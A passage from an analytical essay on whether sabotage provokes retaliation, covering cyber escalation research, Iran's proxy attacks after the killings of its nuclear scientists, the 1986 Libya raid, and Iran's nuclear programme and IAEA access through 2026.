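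The teams with a cyber weapon took more risks. In the severe crisis, 43 teams described plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these plans, 20 relied on a cyber attack alone, 19 combined one with other attacks such as air strikes, and four used no cyber attack. Teams were so confident in the weapon that just over 30% of those without one included it in their plans anyway.

This suggests that cyber attacks can lead to war in a way that doesn't show up in counts of retaliation. A state that thinks its cyber attack has disabled a rival's defences may follow it with bombs, escalating before the victim does anything. The game did not test how victims retaliate, because the vulnerable teams knew about a weakness but had not been attacked through it. The teams also had no live opponent to respond to their choices. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon more effective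 than a real one would probably be, so the game may overstate how often real governments would take these risks.

### Would a worse attack bring a worse reply?

Erica Lonergan told the Atlantic Council that the danger of cyber escalation "remains a matter of debate". One objection to the view that cyber attacks rarely escalate is that past incidents were mostly mild. The Lonergans reply that cyber weapons usually do limited damage, and that even $10 billion in losses from NotPetya did not lead to war. An article in War on the Rocks gives another explanation, that states limit the severity of their operations because they fear retaliation if one turns deadly. On that view, a state that caused many deaths could expect a much harsher response.

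Both explanations predict the same record of mild attacks and mild replies. Leal and Musgrave's experiment gives some support to the second, since deaths increased the demand for harsh retaliation. Real-world evidence to decide between them would have to come from attacks above level 6, and the DCID contains none. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* therefore has to use a hypothetical attack of this severity, one that puts lives at risk for a sustained period, to discuss how Britain could deter a repeat.

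The data may also miss some replies. Valeriano and Jensen acknowledge that there are surely countless operations nobody knows about, and their 33% figure counts only cyber replies. Albania, for example, responded to a destructive cyber attack in 2022 by expelling Iranian diplomats, and considered invoking NATO's collective defence clause. If a quarter of the 183 apparently unanswered operations in the 2000–2016 data drew a secret or non-cyber reply, the share with any reply would rise from 33% to about half.

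Counting hidden retaliation would change the retaliation rate, but it would not overturn the finding that cyber attacks rarely lead to war, because a war is hard to hide. Hidden retaliation matters more to a saboteur who worries about smaller reprisals, such as a killing or an attack through a proxy. The victim's government could conceal their connection to the original incident for years.

A more serious objection is that states may behave differently in a crisis. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, agree that cyber operations can relieve pressure in calmer times, because they are temporary and covert and rarely kill anyone. But they think these operations can increase pressure when war already seems likely. Many cyber weapons work best as a surprise, so each side has a reason to use them early. The Lonergans see a weapon's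 fragility as a reason to save it, but in a crisis it becomes a reason to use the weapon before the other side finds and blocks it.

Even an intrusion that does no damage could be dangerous during a crisis. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of a possible US-China crisis, points out that hackers preparing an attack look much like hackers gathering intelligence. A government that finds them in its military networks may assume an attack is coming and use force. The wargame offers some evidence against this, since the vulnerable teams did not rush to strike first with nuclear weapons. But its severe crisis scenario already included an invasion, so it can't show whether discovering an intruder would start the fighting.

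The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* observes that states had no experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between nuclear-armed equals. It concludes that existing research gave no basis for confidence that such operations would not escalate. This seems right, but it is a reason for uncertainty, not evidence that escalation is likely.

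### Does war change the finding?

Escalation is harder to measure during a war, because the two sides would bomb each other with or without a cyber attack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* reports that studies up to 2020 had found little link between cyber attacks and escalation, even during conflicts. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled satellite modems that Ukrainian forces used, an attack that Western governments blamed on Russia. The timing fits Healey and Jervis's idea that states use cyber weapons early when a war is coming. Russia had already assembled its invasion force, so this is not an example of hacking causing a war.

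The Modern War Institute reported that the DCID team was coding the war in Ukraine separately and from different sources. This approach makes sense for a war with unusually heavy reporting, but it complicates comparison with peacetime. A higher rate of recorded responses in wartime could reflect more reporting rather than more retaliation.

*Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) argues against the common practice of measuring escalation by the number or severity of incidents. It proposes fixed rules for deciding whether a whole campaign counts as part of a conflict and, separately, whether it escalated. These rules could make wartime and peacetime cases easier to compare. The 33% figure still covers only operations from 2016 or earlier.

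Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) argues that the risk of escalation depends partly on how a state builds its networks. If orders to nuclear forces pass through a few central points, an attacker has more to gain by disabling them, and the pressure to escalate deliberately increases. If nuclear and conventional forces share systems, an attack on one may accidentally damage the other. Two equally severe cyber attacks could therefore carry very different risks of war, which a ten-point scale of damage would not capture.

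## Did the killing of Iranian scientists lead to attacks by proxies?

Iran's enemies attacked its scientists as well as its machines. Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four men whom Iran or its enemies connected with the nuclear programme. From 2011, Iranian agents and Hezbollah tried to kill Israelis in countries from Bulgaria to Thailand, a campaign far more violent than Iran's hacking. The assassinations probably helped cause this campaign, but Hezbollah had also been trying since 2008 to avenge one of its own commanders.

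### The killings

On 12 January 2010 a bomb killed Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, a physics professor, outside his home. One morning that November, attackers on motorcycles attached bombs to the cars of two nuclear scientists. Majid Shahriari died and Fereydoon Abbasi survived. Gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad in July 2011, and on 11 January 2012 a magnetic bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, a deputy director at the Natanz enrichment plant.

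Iran blamed Israel and the United States for the killings. Israel neither confirmed nor denied a role, and the United States denied any part in Roshan's death. Ali-Mohammadi, the first scientist killed, had supported the opposition in the 2009 election, and some Iranians suspected their own government of killing him. That explanation became much harder to believe after two bombs targeted nuclear scientists on the same morning.

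Nearly nine years after Roshan's death, on 27 November 2020, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh on a road east of Tehran. Western governments considered him the head of Iran's earlier research on nuclear weapons. Iranian officials said the killers had used a remote-controlled machine gun, and again blamed Israel.

### A campaign in two halves

Matthew Levitt, a former US Treasury intelligence official, gives the fullest account of Iran's response to the first killings in *Hizballah and the Qods Force in Iran's Shadow War with the West* (2013). He traces the campaign to decisions made in January 2010. According to Israeli intelligence officials, Iran's leaders were furious after Ali-Mohammadi's death and felt humiliated that they could not protect a scientist in their own capital. They decided that Hezbollah had to rebuild its overseas branch and that the Quds Force, the Revolutionary Guards'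 foreign operations arm, would carry out attacks itself instead of only supplying Hezbollah's bombers.

Hezbollah suspended its foreign operations for about six months while it replaced and retrained people. It then divided the targets with Iran's Quds Force. Hezbollah would attack Israeli tourists, while a new Quds Force section, Unit 400, would attack Israeli, American, British and Gulf targets, including diplomats. Levitt lists three aims for the attacks: to avenge Hezbollah's dead commander, to retaliate for attacks on the nuclear programme, and to warn that bombing Iran would lead to terrorism around the world.

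| Date and place | Intended target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2011, Istanbul | Israeli consul-general | A bomb exploded but he survived |
| January 2012, Bangkok | Israeli tourists | Police arrested a Hezbollah suspect and found about four tonnes of bomb-making chemicals |
| Early 2012, Baku | American diplomats, a rabbi, a Jewish school | About two dozen arrests |
| 13 February 2012, New Delhi | Israeli embassy car | A magnetic bomb wounded the defence attaché's wife, her driver and some bystanders |
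| 13 February 2012, Tbilisi | A local employee of the Israeli embassy | Police defused the bomb |
| 14 February 2012, Bangkok | Israeli diplomats | Explosives went off in the plotters' house; one of them lost both legs while fleeing |
| 18 July 2012, Burgas, Bulgaria | Israeli tourists | A bomb on a bus killed five Israelis and the Bulgarian driver |

A proxy carried out only one part of this campaign, the Burgas attack. Investigators linked the February attacks to about a dozen Quds Force operatives, so these were Iranian covert operations. A week after Burgas, Levitt (2012) told a Senate committee in *Iran's Support for Terrorism in the Middle East* that Iran both sponsored terrorist groups and carried out attacks through the Quds Force.

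Phone records, travel documents and money transfers connect the attacks in India, Georgia and Thailand, and a Bulgarian court convicted two men in their absence in 2020 for the Burgas bombing. The evidence for the January 2010 decision is weaker. It comes largely from Israeli officials, whose government wanted other countries to treat Iran and Hezbollah as a common threat. Their account may be accurate, but no Iranian order confirming it has become public.

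### Revenge for the scientists or for Mughniyeh?

Imad Mughniyeh, Hezbollah's military commander, died in a bombing in Damascus on 12 February 2008. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, promised Israel "open war". Police stopped a plot to bomb the Israeli and American embassies in Azerbaijan that May, and other plots failed in Egypt and Turkey. The Quds Force helped with several of these plots, all of which came before the first scientist was killed. Some attacks on Israelis abroad would therefore have been likely even without the killings of Iranian scientists.

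The choice of victims helps to separate the motives. In an interview, Levitt says that Hezbollah wanted to avenge Mughniyeh by killing current or former senior Israeli officials, and that it began targeting tourists in 2010 at Iran's request. Nasrallah told a Kuwaiti newspaper in 2011 that Hezbollah could have killed Israeli tourists if it had wanted to, but that its revenge for Mughniyeh had to match his importance. On this evidence, Burgas was part of Iran's campaign. But Nasrallah had another reason to disown attacks on tourists, because the press had exposed a Hezbollah plot against them in Cyprus a few days earlier.

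The motive for the February 2012 attacks is harder to determine. They targeted diplomats, and Majid Alavi, the Quds Force commander in charge, reportedly ordered that they take place as close as possible to the anniversary of Mughniyeh's death. Yet the bombs in India and Georgia closely resembled the one that had killed Roshan a month earlier. Levitt interprets the resemblance as a message of retaliation, but a small magnetic bomb is also a practical way to attack a car in traffic. The operatives had begun scouting targets in April 2011, so Roshan's killing cannot have started the operation, though earlier assassinations could have.

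The evidence is more direct in two other cases. The captured leader of the Baku network told investigators that its plots were meant to avenge the scientists, and the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera reported that the Istanbul bomb was revenge for Ali-Mohammadi. The prisoner may have told interrogators what they wanted to hear, and the newspaper's report is second-hand. But both accounts specifically mention the scientists, which the NSA's intercepts about the bank attacks apparently did not.

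The number of plots also rose. Levitt names only a handful of operations for the two years after Mughniyeh's death, while more than twenty failed in the fifteen months from May 2011. Mughniyeh's death could still have been the only motive for a surge three years later, because Hezbollah, by Levitt's account, spent part of 2010 rebuilding its capacity to attack. The totals also come mostly from security services, which may have publicised Iranian plots more readily as the nuclear dispute worsened.

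Other operations fit neither kind of revenge very well. In 2011 Mansour Arbabsiar, an Iranian-American car salesman acting for Quds Force officers, tried to hire a Mexican drug cartel to kill the Saudi ambassador in Washington. Iran did not publicly blame Saudi Arabia, a regional rival, for the scientists' deaths. America's director of national intelligence thought the plot showed that some Iranian leaders had become more willing to attack inside the United States in response to threats to their government.

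The killing of the scientists best explains the attacks on tourists and Iran's decision to use its own officers. Hezbollah was already trying to attack Israelis abroad because of Mughniyeh's killing, so it needed little persuasion to join a larger campaign. The attacks on diplomats in February 2012 were probably retaliation for both the scientists and Mughniyeh.

### Why did so many plots fail?

Hezbollah had reduced its foreign networks after September 2001 to avoid becoming a target of America's "war on terror", and in 2008 it lost the man who had run them. The Quds Force had gained influence at home after the 2009 protests, and Levitt writes that it promoted mediocre managers too quickly. When it had to organise many attacks at once, it formed teams that had never trained together.

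The operatives' mistakes made them easy to trace. The man who attached the bomb in New Delhi had used a phone number that also turned up in Tbilisi. Operatives travelled on Iranian passports and carried Iranian money. In Thailand some of them spent time with prostitutes, and a photograph on one woman's phone helped police identify accomplices who had fled. Hezbollah and the Quds Force were planning separate attacks in Bangkok, and Hezbollah apparently did not know about the other operation. The Quds Force went ahead even after police had arrested Hezbollah's man.

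Israel's intelligence services helped foil some of the plots. They tipped off the Thai police in January 2012, and had leaked news of the Cyprus plot the year before to disrupt it. Arbabsiar's hired killer was an informant for the US Drug Enforcement Administration.

These failures may make Iran look less capable than it was, because it was attempting a lot in a hurry. Levitt attributes them to the Quds Force sacrificing careful preparation for speed. Some of the plots counted as failures may also never have been close to an attack. In 2012, for example, India deported an Iranian student who had been photographing Jewish sites and reporting to Iranian officials. The student's activities might have been preparation for an attack or ordinary spying.

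### Delay, choice of target and proportion

The first known attack that reports tied to a scientist's death took place in Istanbul, 16 months after the death. The New Delhi bombing came more than 14 months after Shahriari's death, and the Burgas bombing six months after Roshan's. The delay was much shorter in 1992. Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Abbas al-Musawi, in February, and 30 days later a bomb destroyed the Israeli embassy in Buenos Aires. Argentina, Israel and the United States attribute that attack to Hezbollah. The difference suggests that the delay depends heavily on whether the attacker already has people and explosives in place. A year without an attack after an assassination is therefore weak evidence that the targeted state or group has decided not to retaliate.

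The attackers moved from difficult targets to easier ones. Guards at the embassies were better prepared than the Quds Force had expected, so it targeted a diplomat's wife and a local employee instead. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) finds a similar pattern in terrorism more broadly. Metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings and assassinations, and fortifying embassies reduced sieges there but led to more assassinations. A state that sabotages a rival's programme may protect its laboratories and embassies well and still leave its tourists exposed.

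None of the operations in the table targeted an Israeli scientist, the closest equivalent to the Iranians killed. In October 2024, Israeli authorities announced the arrest of seven men from East Jerusalem for plotting to kill a nuclear scientist on Iran's behalf. By then Iran and Israel were exchanging missile fire, so the plot can be explained without the earlier killings of Iranian scientists.

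The campaign was roughly proportionate in deaths. Attackers had killed four scientists and Roshan's driver, and the Burgas bombing killed six people besides the bomber. The plans were much less restrained. Four tonnes of explosive chemicals could have killed far more people, although some of the material was apparently meant for shipment abroad, and the Baku plotters were watching a school. The number of deaths seems to have stayed low more because the plotters lacked skill than because they wanted to match the original harm.

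Both Iran and Hezbollah tried to limit the risk of war. They wanted attacks that they could deny, and after the 2006 war with Israel, Nasrallah reportedly refused to approve any along the Lebanese border. Israel blamed both for the bombing in Burgas, Bulgaria, within hours but did not bomb Iran or Lebanon in response. But Bulgaria's investigation implicated Hezbollah, and in July 2013 the European Union put Hezbollah's military wing on its list of terrorist organisations.

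### After Fakhrizadeh

Iran promised revenge for Fakhrizadeh's killing, and its parliament quickly passed a law requiring higher uranium enrichment. No known attack that killed Israelis can be tied firmly to his death. On 29 January 2021, two months after he died, a small bomb exploded near the Israeli embassy in New Delhi without hurting anyone. Indian media reported that a note at the scene mentioned Fakhrizadeh and Qasem Soleimani, the Quds Force commander whom the United States had killed a year earlier. The note is unusually specific evidence of motive, but anyone wanting to implicate Iran could have written it.

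When the United States killed Soleimani, it claimed responsibility the same day, and Iran fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq five days later. Nobody claimed the killing of Fakhrizadeh, and Iran did not respond with missiles. This difference fits Carson's theory that secrecy lowers the pressure for open retaliation. But Soleimani was far more powerful and popular, and American bases were close to Iran's border, so secrecy may not have been decisive. Iran also attacked Israel openly in April 2024 over the Damascus air strike, even though Israel had not officially admitted to it.

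Plots against Israelis abroad continued. In June 2022 Turkish police arrested members of an alleged Iranian cell in Istanbul, which officials said was planning to kill Israeli tourists. The most likely trigger was the killing of Hassan Sayyad Khodaei, a Revolutionary Guards colonel, by gunmen in Tehran the previous month, rather than Fakhrizadeh's earlier death. Greek police arrested two Pakistani men in March 2023 over a plan to attack a Jewish restaurant in Athens, and Israel blamed Iran for the plan. Brazil arrested suspected Hezbollah recruits that November, a month after the war in Gaza began. In May 2024 Sweden's security service accused Iran of using criminal gangs against Israeli targets there.

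Each of these came after so many Iranian losses that its timing is weak evidence of motive. Diplomacy also seems to have affected this kind of retaliation less than it affected hacking. Iranian cyber attacks on the United States fell during the nuclear talks, but Levitt told Congress in *Hezbollah's Growing Threat against U.S. National Security Interests in the Middle East* (2016) that Iran and Hezbollah had only become closer since the nuclear deal.

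### Why use a proxy at all?

Proxies can act for a state in places its own forces cannot reach, usually for less money than a military operation. Their main attraction is that the sponsor can deny responsibility. PoliSciData, a political science website, summarises a formal model by Zeev Maoz and Belgin San-Akca of how states decide whether to back an armed group against a rival. The more dissatisfied a state is with the existing situation, the more it expects to gain from doing so, but it must also consider how likely the rival is to retaliate.

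An invented example shows why a government may accept a high rate of failure when it uses proxies. Suppose a successful reprisal is worth 10 to the government and a major counter-attack is worth −40. An open strike has a 90% chance of success and a 50% chance of bringing the counter-attack, so its expected value is 9 − 20 = −11. A proxy attack has a 20% chance of success and a 3% chance of bringing the counter-attack, so its expected value is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. The government therefore prefers the proxy, despite the 80% failure rate. If better detective work doubles the risk of a counter-attack to 6%, the proxy's expected value falls to −0.4 and doing nothing becomes the better choice.

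When a state's use of a proxy goes wrong, the cause is usually a version of what economists call the principal-agent problem. The state gives a task to a group that has its own aims and that the state cannot fully supervise. Hezbollah depended on Iran for perhaps $100 million to $200 million a year or more, but under Mughniyeh it had worked to gain some independence. An Israeli intelligence official said in 2008 that the group did not always do what Iran wanted. By 2012 American intelligence described the relationship as a partnership in which Iran was the senior partner.

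A sponsor can reduce this problem by supervising more closely, but supervision leaves evidence. Alavi travelled to Thailand under a false name to oversee the attack there, and calls and messages between the teams helped investigators connect them. Hiring criminals puts more distance between the sponsor and the attack but brings in people who care mainly about money. According to an American law enforcement official, Hezbollah paid gang members $150,000 each to attack the school in Baku. The choice is hardest for weaker states because they have fewer other ways to retaliate and fewer resources for supervising the groups they use.

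### Terrorism between rival states

Statistical studies support the idea that hostile states use militants against each other, though they do not separate retaliation for sabotage from other attacks. In *Interstate Rivalry and Terrorism*, Conrad (2011) compares the yearly number of transnational terrorist attacks in all countries between 1975 and 2003. States in ongoing rivalries suffered more attacks than other states, even after accounting for domestic politics and economic conditions. Conrad argues that researchers cannot reliably identify which governments sponsor terrorists, so he treats this pattern as indirect evidence of sponsorship.

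*Games Rivals Play* (Findley, Piazza and Young, 2012) studies pairs of states instead of single countries. The pairs are "directed", so terrorism by Pakistanis against India counts separately from terrorism by Indians against Pakistan. This design is better suited to the question because it connects the attackers' country with the victims'. The study includes only "politically relevant" pairs, normally neighbours or pairs with at least one major power. Rivalry again predicts more terrorism, under each of several definitions of rivalry, and it explains much of the difference between pairs.

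A government cannot use either study to estimate how much an assassination would raise the risk of a terrorist attack. A rivalry lasts for years, so the comparison is little help in judging what happens in the months after one event. Terrorism can also create or prolong a rivalry, and neighbours that quarrel over territory often have local militants with their own reasons to attack. For Iran, the studies more usefully imply that some plots against Israelis were to be expected in any year. Measuring the effect of the assassinations would require the monthly number of serious plots before and after each killing, including plots that police kept secret.

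### Libya after the American raid of 1986

The American bombing of Libya in 1986 is a useful comparison because it was a single attack on a state that sponsored militants, although it did not target a weapons programme. On 5 April that year, a bomb killed three people at a West Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers. The United States blamed Libya and bombed Tripoli and Benghazi ten days later, using some aircraft based in Britain. Within days, kidnappers in Lebanon killed one American and two British hostages.

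*Assessing the impact of terrorist-thwarting policies* (Enders, Cauley and Sandler, 1990) compares the number of attacks before and after the raid and finds a temporary rise in attacks on American and British targets. A companion study, *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990), finds that the rise was followed by a sustained fall in attacks that needed significant resources, while threats and hoaxes increased. One plausible reason is that the groups had used up people and supplies in the first wave.

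In a 1993 paper, Enders and Sandler used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 to predict attacks from past attacks of every kind, then looked for changes after new policies. They treated the raid and two anti-terrorism laws of 1984 as a single "get tough" policy, and found no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests. Public Safety Canada, reporting a systematic review of the research, also describes a significant short-term increase in attacks after retaliatory strikes by the United States and Israel.

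Simpler counts make the raid look more effective. Ten weeks after the raid, Israeli experts had seen a wave of mostly minor incidents by Libyan-backed groups, followed by a marked drop, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Raid on Libya Curbed Terror, Israelis Believe*. *Terror attacks from M.E. drop sharply*, a newspaper report from April 1987, says that attacks in Western Europe by Middle Eastern groups fell by 47%, from 74 to 39, with most of the drop coming after the raid. But State Department figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Debacle in Chad Causes Kadafi's Worst Crisis* show almost no change in terrorism worldwide between 1985 and 1986. European governments had also tightened security, so the raid alone does not explain the fall in Europe.

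Researchers also disagree about the effects of other reprisals. START's *Retaliation against foreign targets for VEO attacks against US increases VEO activity* (2012), a review of research on violent extremist organisations (VEOs), concludes that most of the evidence points to more attacks after retaliation. It also cites a study of several conflicts that found no effect, and a study of Israel that found only unexpected reprisals reduced terrorism.

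The worst attack that investigators have linked to Libya came 32 months after the raid, in December 1988, when a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. A Scottish court convicted a Libyan intelligence officer, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi, in 2001, and Libya formally accepted responsibility for its officials' actions in 2003. Critics of the conviction have long suspected that Iran hired a Palestinian group to avenge Iran Air Flight 655, which an American warship had shot down less than six months before Lockerbie, killing 290 people. Even if Libya was responsible, revenge for the 1986 raid is only an inferred motive, because Libya and the United States had been in conflict for years.

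Lockerbie strongly affects any judgement of how Libya responded to the 1986 US air raid. A study that counts incidents records it as one attack, and a study that ends a year after the raid omits it. Collins, in *Dissuading State Support of Terrorism*, finds that Libyan-backed attacks became less frequent after 1986 but killed many more people. He credits the UN sanctions of 1992, not the raid, with persuading Libya to give up terrorism.

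## Does sabotage make a state speed up or hide its programme?

A state whose programme is sabotaged can respond by advancing or hiding it. Five days after the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, Iran enacted a law requiring more uranium enrichment and fewer inspections. Iran also had other reasons to advance and hide its programme. In 2018 the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, which had limited Iran's programme in return for sanctions relief, and in 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits.

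Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to 3–5% in most power-station fuel and about 90% in a bomb. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%, and enriching it to 60% takes about 97% of that work. The 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67%.

### The law of December 2020

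Iranian MPs drafted the law at least 25 days before Fakhrizadeh's death. On 2 November 2020, Tasnim's *Iranian MPs Propose ‘Strategic’ Action for Lifting of Sanctions* (2020) described a bill requiring at least 120 kilograms of 20% uranium a year, more advanced centrifuges, and an end to some inspections if sanctions continued. That much uranium contains 24 kilograms of uranium-235, just under the 25 kilograms that the IAEA uses as its benchmark for one bomb. The bill's supporters cited American sanctions, the killing of Qasem Soleimani and earlier sabotage at Natanz.

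Fakhrizadeh's killing sped up the nuclear bill. According to Iran International's *Government, Parliament Dispute Way Forward Over Nuclear Program*, MPs had first classed it as "single urgency", which meant they should consider it within two weeks, but more than three weeks later they had still not passed it. Two days after the killing, they moved it to "double urgency", with 232 of the 246 members present in favour. The Guardian Council, which vets legislation, approved the law on 2 December. International Crisis Group records that President Hassan Rouhani had called the bill "detrimental to the process of diplomatic activities".

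The bill's nuclear provisions hardly changed. The final text, in NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*, has the same 120-kilogram figure and the same five-month deadline for a uranium metal plant. MPs shortened the deadline for ending extra inspections from three months to two, but gave the nuclear agency longer to install 1,000 newer IR-6 centrifuges. The law also set criminal penalties for officials who refused to carry it out, which left Rouhani little room to delay.

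On 1 January 2021 Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, cited the law when he announced that Iran would enrich uranium to 20% at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. Enrichment to that level began three days later. In February Iran told the IAEA that it would stop applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites.

### Sixty per cent within a week

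On 11 April 2021, an explosion at Natanz destroyed the power supply and damaged underground centrifuges. According to The Jerusalem Post, unnamed intelligence sources told Israeli media that the Mossad was responsible and that the damage could delay enrichment there by up to nine months. USIP, an American research institute, reports that Iran announced two days after the explosion that it would enrich uranium to 60% and add 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. IAEA inspectors confirmed on 17 April that enrichment to 60% had begun.

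*Rouhani* (2021), a report by Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, quotes Rouhani telling Iran's enemies that the decision to enrich uranium to 60% was "the answer to your malice". His claim carries some weight because he had opposed the previous increase four months earlier, and the decision came so soon after the explosion that coincidence is unlikely. But the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had already said in February, before the explosion, that Iran might go to 60%, and the December law required the nuclear agency to meet any domestic demand for uranium above 20%. The sabotage probably determined when Iran went to 60%, and perhaps whether it did so at all.

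Iran at first produced only a small amount of uranium enriched to 60%. It used an above-ground pilot plant, and Reuters reported that by 21 April it had cut the number of cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) enriching to that level from two to one. The explosion could therefore reduce how much uranium Iran enriched while leading it to enrich a small amount to a much higher level.

Iran also made this change in full view of inspectors. It was negotiating in Vienna over a return to the 2015 deal, and Davenport, Masterson and Kim of the Arms Control Association suggest that the saboteurs may have wanted to derail those talks. Iran kept negotiating, and uranium at 60% gave it something new to trade away, provided the other governments knew about it.

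### Inspectors shut out after June 2025

Iran became far more secretive after the open strikes of June 2025 than it had after any act of sabotage. On 2 July, a week after the bombing stopped, President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The agency had calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of 60% uranium before the strikes, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That stock would contain about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for more than ten bombs by the agency's yardstick. As the attacks began, Iran told the IAEA that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material and promised to explain them later (Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*). Inspectors still cannot say where the uranium is or how much of it survived.

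The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 is confidential, but the Iranian news site Tabnak published a Persian version, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). In the weeks before the report, inspectors worked only at the Bushehr nuclear power station because Iran refused every other visit they asked for. The agency therefore could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material to weapons, but it did not present this gap in its knowledge as evidence that Iran had done so.

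The IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that day. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe it is in a tunnel complex that the attackers bombed. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that much of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was probably in the same tunnels.

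Satellite images add little certainty. Bloomberg's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported regular, unexplained activity at the enrichment sites that February. Crews could have been repairing equipment, recovering uranium or clearing rubble.

Two attempts to restore inspections failed. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for visits, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's Board of Governors passed a resolution demanding regular reports on its uranium. In June 2026, after a second war began in February, Pezeshkian and President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that provided for diluting the enriched uranium inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Three weeks later, Trump declared the memorandum over.

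Iran has since given several conditions for access. In August its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, wanted a protocol for inspecting sites in wartime to be approved first (Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026)). On 15 November the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors must wait until Iran's conditions were met and "the war has permanently ended" (AFP's *Iran rules out UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites until war ends*). Two weeks later Eslami added that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes.

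Critics take the changing conditions as a sign of bad faith. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not let a member suspend inspections while it waits for the IAEA to make a political statement, and that openness would protect Iran better than secrecy. The legal point is strong, but the claim about protection is weaker because Israel bombed Natanz while it was under inspection.

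Iran's fear that inspections could help its enemies is also plausible. Gharibabadi suspected that the request to visit damaged sites was meant to assess how well American weapons had worked. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, published by the pro-government Iranian outlet ABNA, reports that Tehran believes the United States can see inspectors' information and might use it to choose new targets. Schram suggests that Saddam Hussein may have obstructed inspectors before 2003 for a similar reason. But a government hiding work on a bomb would make the same argument, so the fear does not show what Iran is doing at the sites.

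### What would Iran have done anyway?

The judgements in the last column are rough, because nobody can observe what Iran would have done without the attacks.

| Change to the programme | Most recent trigger | Likely without that trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the 2015 deal exceeded, from 2019 | US withdrawal and renewed sanctions | Unlikely so soon |
| Law requiring 20% enrichment, December 2020 | Killing of Fakhrizadeh, 5 days earlier | Probable, but later |
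| 60% enrichment, April 2021 | Explosion at Natanz, 6 days earlier | Possible, but unlikely that month |
| Fourfold rise in 60% output, announced in November 2024 | Critical resolution by the IAEA's Board | Uncertain, but no attack was needed |
| New Isfahan plant declared, June 2025 | Another Board resolution, the same day | Uncertain, but the declaration preceded the bombing |
| Inspectors kept out of bombed sites, since June 2025 | Open war | Unlikely on this scale |

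Iran would probably have expanded its nuclear programme by 2021 even without sabotage. Sanctions gave it a reason to build bargaining power, and it had already enriched uranium to 20% between 2010 and early 2014. In November 2024 it announced a rise in output in response to a diplomatic censure, so it evidently uses enrichment to respond to many kinds of pressure, including sabotage.

The strongest reason to think that Fakhrizadeh's killing mattered is its timing. Joe Biden had just won the US presidential election and had pledged to return to the nuclear deal, which Rouhani wanted too. If the bill had followed an ordinary timetable, Rouhani might have held it up until Biden took office in January. The killing made it harder for any MP to support waiting. Even with a delay, the two presidents might not have restored the deal, because they disagreed about who should move first.

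Iran began moving its programme underground before the best-known sabotage. It had built Natanz's main halls below ground and started on Fordow before anyone discovered Stuxnet. Eslami says Iran built underground sites because of the threat of American and Israeli attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq would have been reason enough to build underground.

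Sabotage led Iran to move at least one more facility underground. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges, and two months later Salehi said Iran was building a replacement inside the nearby mountains. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that studies satellite images, now considers the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, beside Natanz, a possible place for Iran to rebuild its centrifuge programme.

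### Did the attacks buy time?

Supporters of the attacks can point to physical damage. The 2025 bombing destroyed or badly damaged every known Iranian enrichment plant except the one at Isfahan, whose condition is unknown. Uranium enriched to 60% is close to weapons grade, but Iran would still need either working centrifuges to enrich it further or a bulkier weapon design that could use it as it is. It would then need people and workshops to make the bomb. Each step takes longer when a country's enemies are watching for it.

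The same supporters argue, as The Jewish Press does, that Iran's stockpile caused the strikes, so the strikes cannot explain the nuclear danger. The stockpile did come before the strikes of June 2025, but this argument leaves out an earlier attack. Iran produced all of its 60% uranium after the Natanz explosion of April 2021. If that explosion led Iran to start producing it, the earlier attack helped create the stockpile that later attackers wanted to destroy.

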